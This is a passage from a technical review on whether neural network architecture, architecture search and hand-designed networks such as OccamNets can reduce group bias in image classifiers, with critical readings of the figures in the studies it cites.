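*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) reports a much larger test on Dollar Street and a similar collection, GeoDE, covering 98 models and 16 architectures. Most are public models with different training histories, and some are vision-language models with far more pretraining data. Its breadth makes the test useful for following progress in the field, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture.

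### Heart scans with a controlled mix of patients

*An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2023) controlled group proportions more carefully than the other comparisons, but it tested segmentation rather than classification. The networks outlined the chambers and muscle of the heart in MRI scans. The study compared three convolutional networks (U-Net, nnU-Net and DeepLabv3+) with a transformer, Swin-Unet.

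Every training set had 176 people. In one series, the share of women rose from 0% to 100% in five steps, while half of each sex was Black and half White. A second series varied the share of Black people in the same way, with equal numbers of women and men. The researchers also matched the groups by age. Varying the shares let them measure how strongly each network responds to a skew, which they could not do with a single biased dataset.

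The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the network's outline $B$ overlaps an expert's outline $A$:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

It is 1 when the two outlines match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap.

In the experiment on sex, men's largest advantage in median Dice was 0.042 with U-Net, 0.021 with DeepLabv3+, 0.015 with Swin-Unet and 0.004 with nnU-Net. Swin-Unet, the transformer, fell in the middle there but was the most sensitive to the choice of training set in the experiment on race. Its median Dice for Black patients varied by 0.21 across the five training sets, compared with 0.15 for U-Net and 0.048 for DeepLabv3+.

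Lee and colleagues say that 0.21 is 9.1 times 0.048, but it is about 4.4 times. They seem to have divided by 0.023, the corresponding figure for White patients. The gap is still large, but architecture may not explain all of it, because only Swin-Unet was pretrained. The networks also used settings from different earlier studies, and those for DeepLabv3+ came from work on everyday photographs.

The two most similar networks were U-Net and nnU-Net, which is based on U-Net and adds, among other things, a step that cleans up the outlines and a way of combining several trained networks. U-Net had the largest sex gap, while nnU-Net had no significant one. In the experiment on race, however, U-Net had a significant gap only when the training set contained no Black patients, while nnU-Net had significant gaps over much of the range of training-set compositions. A ranking by sex gap would therefore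 mislead someone concerned about race, even within one family of networks. The test set had only 84 people, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

### Classes that lose accuracy under cropping

A group can also be a class of objects. Training usually includes random cropping, which raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy on particular classes, for instance because a cropped dress may look like a cropped coat. Angelakis and Rass (2024) asked whether the architecture affects when this happens in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*. They trained ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2S and a small Swin from scratch on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, averaged four runs for each strength of cropping, and tuned each network's basic settings separately.

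Cropping strength is the percentage by which the crop shortens each side of the image. Accuracy on dresses began to fall rapidly at a cropping strength of 30% with EfficientNet, 40% with ResNet and 47% with Swin. Accuracy on coats began to fall rapidly at 23% with ResNet and 30% with Swin. Accuracy on trousers and sandals stayed high with Swin even under very strong cropping. Angelakis and Rass conclude that the choice of architecture can reduce this kind of bias, though Swin's best accuracy was slightly below ResNet's.

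The delay amounts to only a few pixels. The images are 32 pixels wide, so a strength of 40% leaves a crop of 19 × 19 pixels and 47% leaves one of 17 × 17. For coats, the crops are 25 and 22 pixels wide. Each delay is two steps in the series of strengths that Angelakis and Rass tried. ResNet and EfficientNet, which are both convolutional, are three steps apart on dresses, so switching between families makes no more difference here than switching within one.

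On ImageNet, the architectures behaved much more alike. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) mainly studied ResNet-50 in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, but repeated their tests on EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-S. Strong cropping lowered accuracy on some classes in all three, and many of the affected classes were the same for ResNet and EfficientNet. Despite its self-attention, ViT-S also confused similar pairs, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

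Part of the apparent harm comes from the labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class, but the original annotation gives each only one label. On the 50 classes where ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy, strong cropping lowered it by about 5 points under the original labels, but by about 1 point when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every correct label. Some of the network's apparent bias therefore consists of predicting a valid label other than the one in the dataset.

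Kirichenko and colleagues also found a remedy that worked for both architecture families. Strong crops of a car can look like a wheel, so the network learns to label pictures of wheels as "car". Cropping the car images less strongly solves this, though doing the same to the wheel images does not. Adjusting the cropping for a small number of classes like "car" raised accuracy on the affected classes by about 2.5 points with ResNet-50. With ViT-S, changing ten classes raised it by 3.2 points, from 52.3% to 55.5%.

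### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "held fixed" refers to what the networks in each comparison had in common, and the third column lists the main differences other than architecture.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What else differed | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, by gender | Fine-tuning images, pretraining on ImageNet | Fine-tuning schedule, layers retrained | Larger accuracy loss for ViTs, which ended near chance |
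| Fake faces, African and East Asian | Training images, preparation of images, pretraining on ImageNet | Details of the pretraining and fine-tuning recipes | About equal for ResNet-18 and DeiT-S |
| Fake faces, Central Asian | As above | As above; threshold suited the networks unequally | More genuine faces rejected by ResNet-18 |
| Gender from faces | Adience images for training or fine-tuning | Pretraining, model size | Smaller for large pretrained models; favoured group depended on the test set |
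| Career and family associations | ViT architecture, ImageNet images | Training objective and recipe | Stronger with MoCo than with MAE |
| Household objects, by region | Training data | Sampling of test images, varied for both networks | Reversed for bookcases |
| Heart scans, by sex | Patients, augmentation | Pretraining, settings, extra steps in nnU-Net | Largest for U-Net, smallest for nnU-Net |
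| Heart scans, by race | As above | As above | Largest for Swin-Unet, smallest for DeepLabv3+ |
| Clothing under cropping | Images, cropping, no pretraining | Settings tuned for each network | Losses began latest for Swin, earliest for EfficientNet |
| ImageNet classes under cropping | Images, type of cropping | Training recipe | Similar losses for ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-S |

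## Architectures designed or searched for to reduce group gaps

The networks compared so far were designed for high average accuracy, not for small gaps between groups. A few researchers have also aimed to keep those gaps small. Most of them use neural architecture search, in which a program tries many combinations of layers and keeps those that score best. One team instead designed a network by hand to make spurious cues harder to use.

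### Searching with two objectives

A search that considers only error can rank all its candidates in a single order, but this may be impossible if the difference between groups matters too. *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2023) measured the error of several face-recognition networks and their disparity between men and women. Two existing convolutional networks, DPN and ReXNet, had errors of 3.56% and 4.09%, and both had a disparity of 0.27. SMAC_301, a network found by search, had an error of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23. One network dominates another if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. DPN and SMAC_301 both dominate ReXNet, but neither dominates the other. Together they form the Pareto front of these three networks, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Choosing between them requires a judgement about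 how much extra error a smaller disparity is worth.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two approaches. Some methods look for the whole front, often by imitating evolution, but these scale poorly to large neural networks. Deep learning therefore mostly relies on scalarisation, which combines the objectives into one weighted score. Dooley and colleagues used a form of scalarisation called ParEGO. For an error $e$ and a disparity $d$, rescaled to the same range, it minimises

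$$\max(\lambda_1 e,\;\lambda_2 d)+0.05\,(\lambda_1 e+\lambda_2 d).$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ add up to one. ParEGO keeps drawing new ones, so that the search explores different parts of the front.

### A search on gender-balanced faces

Dooley and colleagues studied face identification, which means finding a person's other photographs in a collection. The network turns every photograph into a list of features, and its answer is the photograph with the closest features. If that photograph shows someone else, the answer is an error. The rank of a photograph is the number of pictures of other people that come before the first picture of the right person, so a correct answer has rank 0. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks of men and women:

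$$\left|\frac{1}{|D_{\text{men}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{men}}}\text{rank}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{women}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{women}}}\text{rank}(x)\right|.$$

This measure depends heavily on the ranks of the misidentified photographs. At an error rate of 3.25%, about 97 in 100 photographs have rank 0. If men and women had the same error rate, a rank disparity of 2.18 would mean that the average rank of their misidentified photographs differed by 2.18 / 0.0325, or about 67.

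The researchers first trained 29 existing architectures, including ResNets, MobileNets and several transformers, on gender-balanced subsets of CelebA and VGGFace2. They combined each architecture with three loss functions and several choices of optimiser and learning rate, for a total of 355 runs. Among runs with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2, so choosing the most accurate network is not a reliable way to get the fairest one. The number of parameters had no significant correlation with fairness.

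Chance may partly explain the weak correlation. When Dooley and colleagues later retrained the best networks with three seeds each, the results for some, such as VoVNet and DenseNet, varied a great deal. Such random variation weakens any correlation, so error and disparity may be more closely related than they appear in the 355 runs.

The Pareto front on CelebA included four convolutional designs (DPN, ReXNet, VoVNet and ResNet) and one transformer, TNT. On VGGFace2 it consisted of DPN and ReXNet. Dooley and colleagues built their search around DPN, which had the lowest error on both datasets. DPN repeats a block of three convolutions. In the search, each convolution could be 1 × 1, 3 × 3 or 5 × 5, with a normalisation step before it, after it or not at all, which gives 729 possible blocks. The search program, SMAC, chose the loss function, optimiser and learning rate at the same time. It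 trained candidates for 25 epochs and continued to 100 only with the promising ones. Since all 729 blocks are convolutional, the search could not test whether self-attention would have been fairer.

The search produced one network for VGGFace2 and three for CelebA. The table shows their error and rank disparity next to those of existing networks, with and without label flipping, an older correction that deliberately mislabels some training images of the better-served group.

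| Network | Training set | Error, disparity | With label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_301 (found) | VGGFace2 | 3.66%, 0.23 | 4.95%, 0.18 |
| DPN | VGGFace2 | 3.56%, 0.27 | 5.87%, 0.32 |
| ReXNet | VGGFace2 | 4.09%, 0.27 | 5.73%, 0.45 |
| Swin | VGGFace2 | 5.47%, 0.38 | 5.75%, 0.44 |
| SMAC_000 (found) | CelebA | 3.25%, 2.18 | 5.20%, 0.03 |
| SMAC_010 (found) | CelebA | 4.14%, 2.27 | 12.27%, 5.46 |
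| SMAC_680 (found) | CelebA | 3.22%, 1.96 | 12.42%, 4.50 |
| ArcFace baseline | CelebA | 11.30%, 4.60 | 13.56%, 2.70 |

Dooley and colleagues give DPN's error on VGGFace2 as 3.56% in their main table but 3.98% in most of their supplementary comparisons. They say that their networks dominate all other high-performing architectures, which is true on VGGFace2 only with the higher figure. With the lower one, DPN is slightly more accurate than their SMAC_301 and has nearly the same disparity.

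The improvement on CelebA is larger, though its size is uncertain because the error of the ArcFace baseline is 11.30% in the table and 4.35% in the text. One existing configuration, DPN with the MagFace loss, remained on the front in the final test, but its error was about 13%, compared with 3% to 4% for the networks found by the search.

The paper's most striking number, a rank disparity of 0.03 that Dooley and colleagues describe as a 98.9% improvement, is weak evidence of what the search achieved. SMAC_000 reached it after label flipping, which also raised that network's error by almost two points. The same correction more than doubled the disparity of SMAC_010 and SMAC_680 and pushed their errors above 12%. Flipping increased the error of all eight networks and reduced the disparity of only three. A disparity near zero can also arise by chance, if the correction worsens one group's average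 rank until it matches the other's.

### Is the bias inherent to the architecture?

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Their training sets had equal numbers of men and women, so a shortage of one gender cannot explain the gaps. For the same reason, the experiment did not test whether a good architecture can offset such a shortage.

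They also cite an earlier finding that untrained face-recognition networks have the same biases as trained ones, to about the same extent. An untrained network has learned nothing from a training set, so the training set can't cause its biases, but the test photographs could. If the women's photographs resemble one another more than the men's do, almost any network will confuse women more often. The architecture would be a better explanation if untrained networks of different designs had clearly different gaps between groups.

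A further difficulty is that the search changed the training recipe along with the architecture. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Importance of Architectures and Hyperparameters for Fairness in Face Recognition*, credited both architectures and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) with reducing bias, which is closer to what was tested. On LFW, a different set of faces from the VGGFace2 images used for training, DPN's accuracy was 93.0% after training with one optimiser and 78.7% with another. SMAC_301, a network found by the search, reached 96.6%. Changing the recipe therefore shifted DPN's accuracy by 14 points, while SMAC_301 beat the better DPN by less than 4.

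The networks found by the search also have little in common. According to the codes in their names, SMAC_000 and SMAC_010 have only 1 × 1 convolutions in the searched block, which cannot combine neighbouring positions, while SMAC_680 has two 5 × 5 convolutions. The paper's text describes a 3 × 3 convolution as a preferred operation, which does not fit these codes. If the codes are right, very different blocks led to similar disparities on CelebA. The search consistently favoured the CosFace loss function, which is part of the training recipe.

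Searching the same 729 blocks with two other programs, MO-ASHA and NSGA-II, gave worse rank disparities. On VGGFace2, their networks had disparities of 0.408 and 0.599, well above the unmodified DPN's 0.27. Their error ratios were slightly better than SMAC_301's, so the ranking of the three searches depends on the fairness measure.

One result that supports Dooley and colleagues' view is that the networks did well on groups that played no part in the search. On AgeDB, the largest difference in accuracy between four age groups was 18.8 points for SMAC_301 and 21.1 to 28.9 points for existing networks trained on VGGFace2. For the three networks found on CelebA, it was 19.6 to 26.5 points, compared with 27.2 and 31.3 for two versions of DPN. The found networks were also much more accurate, at about 80% compared with 59% to 72%, which may be why their gaps were smaller. Relative to average error,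 SMAC_301 had a larger gap than DPN (18.8 points with an error of 20%, against 22.5 points with an error of 28%). On RFW, a set of faces labelled by race, the found networks were on the Pareto front in all ten comparisons but dominated the other networks in only five.

Dooley and colleagues also tested how much information about gender the features contain, by training small classifiers to predict a person's gender from the last two layers of four networks. Using the last layer, the classifiers were right 70% of the time for SMAC_301 and 86% to 91% for three versions of DPN. Using the layer before it, they were right 68% of the time for SMAC_301 and 94% to 95% for DPN. The versions of DPN differ only in their recipe, and their results are much closer to each other than to those of SMAC_301, so the architecture probably contributed to the difference. However, less information about gender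 does not guarantee equal accuracy, and on VGGFace2 the disparities of SMAC_301 and DPN were almost the same.

A better test would compare the variation between architectures with the variation between training recipes for the same architecture. The raw results of the 355 runs are public and would allow a first attempt. *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS* (Das and Dooley, 2023) extended the joint search to tabular data.

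### Better architecture or more data

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Larger The Fairer?*, kept the recipe fixed, which makes their search easier to interpret. They wanted networks small enough for a phone that would recognise five skin diseases equally well on light and dark skin. In their search, called FaHaNa, a controller network proposes an architecture, the program trains it, and the controller receives a reward:

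$$R=\alpha A-\beta U,\qquad U=\sum_g|A_g-A|.$$

Here $A$ is the overall accuracy and $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$. With two groups, the unfairness score $U$ equals the group gap. Architectures that are too slow or too inaccurate get a reward of −1. Sheng and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1.

With these weights, maximising the reward was nearly the same as maximising worst-group accuracy. The published accuracies imply that only about 1% of the test images showed dark skin, so overall accuracy was almost equal to accuracy on light skin. Subtracting the gap from overall accuracy therefore leaves roughly the accuracy on dark skin. For example, MobileNetV2, an existing small network, has a reward of 0.578 and an accuracy of 0.580 on dark skin.

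To save time, Sheng and colleagues froze the early layers of MobileNetV2, where the features of light-skin and dark-skin images differed little, and searched only the later ones. This reduced the number of possible networks from $10^{19}$ to $10^9$ and the search time from 177 hours to 66. For the final comparison, they trained every network from scratch for 500 epochs with the same settings.

FaHaNa-Small classified 61.7% of the dark-skin images correctly, compared with 58.0% for MobileNetV2, which has about five times as many parameters. The larger FaHaNa-Fair reached 66.7%, compared with 65.4% for ResNet-50. All the published accuracies on dark skin correspond to whole numbers out of 81, so the group almost certainly had 81 test images. If so, FaHaNa-Small got three more images right than MobileNetV2, and FaHaNa-Fair got one more right than ResNet-50. The figures come from the fairest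 of several trained versions of each network.

The differences were much larger among the existing networks. MnasNet 0.5 was right on only 27 of the 81 images. The recipe and the data were held fixed, so the choice of a small convolutional network clearly mattered. Larger networks tended to have smaller gaps, but ResNet-34 had a larger gap than ResNet-18, and the large version of MobileNetV3 had a larger gap than the small one.

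Sheng and colleagues argue that architecture may matter more than balancing the data. As evidence, they report an unfairness score of 0.1820 for ResNet-18 without extra data and 0.2280 for MnasNet 0.5 even with five times as much dark-skin data. But their tables list 0.2155 for ResNet-18 and 0.1824 for MnasNet 0.5 with the extra data, which contradicts their argument because the network with the worse architecture and more data has the smaller gap.

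The same tables allow a broader comparison for six small networks:

| Network | Gap, original data | Gap, five times the dark-skin data |
|---|---|---|
| FaHaNa-Small | 19.7 points | 13.7 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| MnasNet 1.0 | 29.1 | 15.9 |
| ProxylessNAS (mobile) | 30.9 | 14.7 |
| MobileNetV3 (small) | 32.5 | 19.2 |
| MnasNet 0.5 | 45.2 | 18.2 |

On the original data, the group gaps of the best and worst networks differed by 25 points. Adding dark-skin images cut that difference to less than 6 points, and even the worst network then had a slightly smaller gap than FaHaNa-Small had on the original data. Architecture mattered more when dark-skin images were scarce. FaHaNa-Small still had the smallest gap after balancing, so choosing a fairer architecture and balancing the data can be combined.

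The light-skin and dark-skin images also came largely from different public collections, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how the photographs were taken.

### Adding self-attention or data to the search

FaHaNa uses only convolutional blocks. In *Fast and Fair Medical AI on the Edge through Neural Architecture Search*, Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) searched for hybrid networks, called HeViFa, that begin with convolution and end with self-attention. Their fairness score is the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest, so a score of 1 means all groups have the same accuracy. On a mixture of skin images much like the one used for FaHaNa, MobileNetV2 scored 0.714, the small transformer DeiT-Tiny 0.881 and HeViFa-Small 0.937. The researchers think attention helps on dark skin because it takes in the whole image.

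The convolutional networks may have been tested on different images. Their accuracies match those published in the FaHaNa study to two decimal places, even though the training schedule was different. Dark-skin images make up 18% of the mixture here, compared with about 1% of the test images in the FaHaNa study.

The second dataset, Fitzpatrick17k, has six skin types and three classes of skin condition. The most common class by far is "non-neoplastic" (not a tumour), whose share rises from 70% of images of the lightest skin to 83% of images of the darkest. The first row of the table shows the score of a classifier that always answers "non-neoplastic", assuming the test images have the same mix as the whole dataset.

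| Classifier | Mean accuracy over skin types | Lowest accuracy / highest |
|---|---|---|
| Always "non-neoplastic" | 75.3% | 0.833 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.4% | 0.677 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.1% | 0.735 |
| FaHaNa-Small | 76.1% | 0.839 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 77.1% | 0.839 |
| HeViFa-Small | 80.1% | 0.876 |

A classifier that gives every image the same answer would beat ResNet-50 on both measures and nearly match DeiT-Tiny on fairness, so DeiT-Tiny's lead over ResNet-50 is poor evidence that self-attention reduces gaps between skin types. Every network in the table was least accurate on the lightest skin, so the explanation about dark skin does not fit this dataset. HeViFa-Small does clearly better than the constant classifier. It scored 0.136 higher than a purely convolutional version of similar size and 0.042 higher than a purely attention-based one.

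Some of the same researchers later extended the search to include the data and the training method (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset*). Their method, BiaslessNAS, chooses how to sample the training images, which loss to use and which layers to combine. They argue that these choices affect one another, so optimising them one at a time may miss the fairest combination. They report a 2.55% gain in accuracy and a 65.5% improvement in fairness over traditional architecture search. Searching for all three together may be sensible engineering, but these figures do not isolate the architecture's contribution, since the sampling and the loss can reduce a gap without any change in architecture.

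In the public reviews from MICCAI, the medical-imaging conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the comparison included only very small networks and no established methods for reducing bias. The search takes up to a day on one graphics processor, and the reviewer argued that one could train a much larger and probably better network in that time. Sheng and colleagues replied that they were targeting small networks for real-time use, that a search is needed only once per application, and that other bias-reduction methods could be added to their framework. They also explained that the competitor listed as "FairNAS" was FaHaNa-Fair with its published figures, but their reply did not persuade the reviewer. The face-recognition experiments of Dooley and colleagues took far more computation than this search, at 88,493 hours of processor time, or about ten years on one graphics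 processor.

*Learning by Grouping* (2023) combines architecture search with separate models for different groups of images. Accuracy and fairness improved with both searched architectures and fixed, human-designed ones, and the researchers attribute the improvement to the grouping.

### A network designed to use less of the image

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, instead designed a network by hand. The name refers to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. An OccamNet is meant to use only as many layers and as much of the image as it needs. If a digit's shape is enough to recognise it, the network should not need to use the background too.

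The starting point is an ordinary convolutional network such as ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks. Shrestha and colleagues attach an exit to each block, so the network can give an answer before it reaches the end. It processes an image as follows:

1. After a block, the exit turns the features into a map that has a score for every class at every location.
2. Averaging the map over all locations gives the exit's prediction.
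3. A gate, which is a very small network of its own, estimates the probability that this prediction is right.
4. If the estimate is at least 50%, the network gives its answer. Otherwise the image goes on to the next block.

Training adds two pressures. One discourages the network from using many locations. Let $c^l$ be the class probabilities at location $l$, $c_y^l$ the probability of the correct class there and $\bar c_y$ its average over the map. The extra loss is

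$$\sum_l \mathbb{1}\big(c_y^l<\bar c_y\big)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(c^l,\text{uniform}\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and KL measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all classes. At locations with below-average evidence for the correct class, the network thus learns to favour no class at all, and only the remaining locations contribute to the prediction.

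The second pressure makes later exits focus on images that are hard for earlier ones. If the previous gate's score for an image is $g$, the next exit gives the image a weight of $1-g+0.1$, so a score of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.2 and a score of 0.1 gives a weight of 1. The first exit instead gives more weight to images it already gets right, which deliberately makes it strongly biased. Its gate then marks the remaining images as hard, so they get more weight at the second exit. The network does not use the first exit after training.

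### How OccamNets performed

Shrestha and colleagues used three datasets with misleading cues. In Biased MNIST, the task is to recognise a digit. Six other properties, including the digit's colour and size, the background texture and nearby letters, each match the digit in 95% of training images. COCO-on-Places shows objects pasted onto backgrounds that mostly go with one kind of object. BAR has photographs of six actions, such as climbing, in settings that differ between training and testing. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five runs, on test images without the training set's correlations (for BAR, with different ones). PGI is an existing training method that tries to make predictions similar across groups.

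| Network | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-18 with PGI | 48.6% | 42.7% | 53.6% |
| OccamNet version of ResNet-18 | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |
| OccamNet version with PGI | 69.6% | 43.6% | 55.9% |

The OccamNet did better than PGI on the first two datasets, without needing the group labels that PGI received. On BAR, it beat the plain ResNet by 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation between runs (1.9 points). OccamNet versions of two other convolutional networks also improved on the originals, by 25 and 10 points on Biased MNIST and by about 5 points each on COCO-on-Places. The comparison did not include last-layer retraining, which refits only a network's final linear layer on group-balanced images.

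The OccamNet is nearly as accurate as ResNet-18 when the data are less biased. On 100 ImageNet classes, its top five answers included the correct label for 92.1% of images, compared with 92.6% for ResNet-18. When trained on only a quarter of the Biased MNIST training set, the OccamNet outperformed a ResNet-18 trained with PGI on the full set.

Which cues the design suppresses depends on where they are. For each cue in Biased MNIST, the gap is the accuracy on digits that come with their usual colour, size or other property minus the accuracy on the rest:

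| Cue | ResNet-18 gap | OccamNet gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby letters | 11.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Background texture | 43.7 | 18.5 |
| Digit colour | 46.4 | 34.8 |
| Digit size | 55.9 | 32.9 |

A network that uses only a few locations can leave out the letters, which lie outside the digit, but not colour and size, which belong to the digit itself. Because the design favours small regions, it could backfire if the spurious cue were small and the core cue spread out, as with a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray and a disease that affects the whole lung. Shrestha and colleagues did not test a case like this.

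The network's greater robustness seems to come from training it with several exits, not from letting images leave early. On Biased MNIST, the three usable exits would score 65.1%, 65.5% and 65.5% if each had to classify every image. A version with a single exit at the end scored only 35.9%, slightly below the ordinary ResNet.

The gates themselves can rely on the spurious cue. In one run on COCO-on-Places, the first usable exit was right on 94.7% of the images it released when the backgrounds matched those in training. When the backgrounds no longer went with the objects, it was right on only 27.5% of the images it released, although it would have been right on 40.1% of all the images. Its gate was evidently releasing images whose backgrounds made wrong answers look reliable.

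The gains from OccamNets also come only partly from architecture. Removing the loss that limits the number of locations, while keeping the same layers, lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 48.2% on Biased MNIST and from 43.4% to 37.1% on COCO-on-Places. More than half of the improvement over ResNet-18 thus depends on this training loss. The researchers also tuned their settings on validation images that lacked the training set's correlations, and someone with only biased data would not have such images.

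## Whether an architecture can cancel a dataset's bias

An architecture would cancel a dataset's bias if training on the skewed data left a group gap no larger than training on balanced data does. None of the searched or hand-designed networks has demonstrably met this standard. FaHaNa-Small, for example, still narrowed its gap by six points when it received more images of dark skin. The argument that some architecture could do it has five steps:

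1. The skewed training set is compatible with both fairer and less fair rules.
2. The architecture influences which of these rules a network learns.
3. Some architecture therefore leads to the fairer rule.
4. Someone who has the skewed data can recognise that architecture.
5. Its advantage carries over to new data.

Architecture has a well-established influence. In the linear example, two networks learned opposite rules from the same images. Training also has an influence. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed one patch at a time from a ViT's input and compared how much its confidence fell for patches inside and outside the object's bounding box. ViTs with the same architecture but different training methods differed substantially in how much they relied on patches outside the box.

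### Skewed data that still contain the answer

Waterbirds does admit a fairer rule. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on each version and measured worst-group accuracy on the usual test images and on birds against plain grey:

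| Background matches bird in training | Usual test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without a background, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. Even the one trained without conflict examples had learned the core cue. On the usual images, the background outweighed the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a waterbird contributes +2 and a land background −3, the total is −1 and the network classifies the image as "landbird". It classifies the same bird correctly against a grey background.

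The drop from 73.8% to 38.4% shows how much the conflict examples matter. Ghosal and colleagues found similar evidence when they removed waterbirds on land. When the correlation is only partial, these examples provide information about which cue defines the label. An architecture can therefore help by learning more from the 240 conflict examples in the standard training set.

### Two cues that always agree

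If the background matches the bird in every training image, nothing in the images or labels indicates which of the two defines the label. Suppose that a core cue $c$ and a spurious cue $s$ each have two values and always agree in training. If we now declare $s$ to be the core cue, the training set stays exactly the same, so the same architecture and recipe produce the same classifier. On a conflict example the cues point to different labels, and every answer is right for exactly one of the two tasks. The accuracies on conflict examples therefore satisfy

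$$\text{acc}_c+\text{acc}_s=1.$$

The ResNet-50 trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the bird classified the bird correctly in 38.4% of its worst group. Bird and background conflict in those images, so its other answers, 61.6%, matched the background. An architecture that raised accuracy on birds to 90% would lower accuracy on backgrounds to 10%. Every architecture therefore averages 50% across the two tasks on conflict examples, which parallels Scimeca and colleagues' proposition that no network can score 100% for two cues.

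An architecture that leads to the fairer rule may well exist for a given task, but the same architecture amplifies the bias in the mirror-image task. The training set does not contain the knowledge needed to choose it.

### A network that cannot use colour

Colour is the clearest example of such knowledge. Colored MNIST, which *Fishr* (2021) describes in detail, is a set of red and green handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a classifier that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour matches the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set.

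In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), an MLP trained in the standard way on coloured digits did well on the training sets but worse than chance on the test set, because it relied mainly on colour. A network that first removed all colour from its input scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set. Because it discards colour, this network always gives a red 3 and an otherwise identical green 3 the same answer, whatever data it is trained on. Convolution and self-attention don't guarantee that a network will ignore backgrounds or faces, since they only make some cues easier to learn than others.

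The colour has to be removed completely. The usual greyscale formula gives green about twice the weight of red, so a pure red digit would come out darker than a pure green one, and the network could still tell them apart.

The same network fails when colour is the core cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes this reversed case, with some networks given only the greyscale digit and others only the colour. If the percentages are simply swapped, a network that recognises every digit but can't use colour would be right on about 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. A network given only the colour would be right on 75% of both.

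Medical images can pose both problems at once. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches on the skin appear only beside benign lesions. A colour-blind network would find the patches harder to use, though it could still detect their outlines. It would also lose the colour of the lesion, one of the four signs in the ABCD rule for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). Gender is even harder to remove from a photograph of a face, because it shows in many features.

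### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Biased labels are a different problem from rare conflict examples, because learning more from the data makes the result worse. Suppose annotators label 95% of the blond women in a training set "blond", but only 40% of the blond men. A network that can distinguish men from women fits these labels best by giving blond women a 95% probability of being blond and blond men a 40% probability. With a 50% threshold, it then classifies every blond man as not blond. A more capable network gets closer to these probabilities, so it reproduces the annotators' error more faithfully.

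A network that could not tell men from women would give all 1,000 people a probability of 89.5% and classify the men correctly. But the data give no reason to prefer that network, because the labels would look the same if 60 of the men really had light brown hair, and then the correction would be a mistake. No architecture can distinguish these cases on its own, so someone has to check the labels in both the training and test sets.

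### Recognising the fairer network

When the evaluation data has the same skew as the training set, the more biased network may have the higher average accuracy. On images skewed like the Waterbirds training set, a network that uses only the bird and is right 93% of the time in every group scores slightly lower than one that uses only the background, which scores 95%. Telling the two apart usually requires group labels, which identify both the bird and the background in each validation image.

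Even with group labels, choosing among many networks is unreliable when a group is small. If ten networks all have a true accuracy of 89% on the waterbirds on land in the validation set and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear about four percentage points more accurate than it is.

Group labels also make cheaper remedies possible. Group-robust training, the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that currently does worst:

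$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. It needs a group label for every training image, and finding good settings takes several full training runs. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, needs group labels only for a small held-out set.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' method works as follows on Waterbirds:

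1. Fine-tune the whole network on the skewed training set with standard training. This step uses no group labels.
2. Discard the final linear layer. What remains, $e$, turns an image $x$ into a list of features $e(x)$, which has 2,048 numbers for ResNet-50.
3. Take an equal number of validation images from each group. The smallest group has 133, so this gives 532 images in which the background says nothing about the bird.
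4. Fit a new linear layer to the features of these images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the resulting weights.

With the labels written as $y=\pm1$, the new layer's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimise

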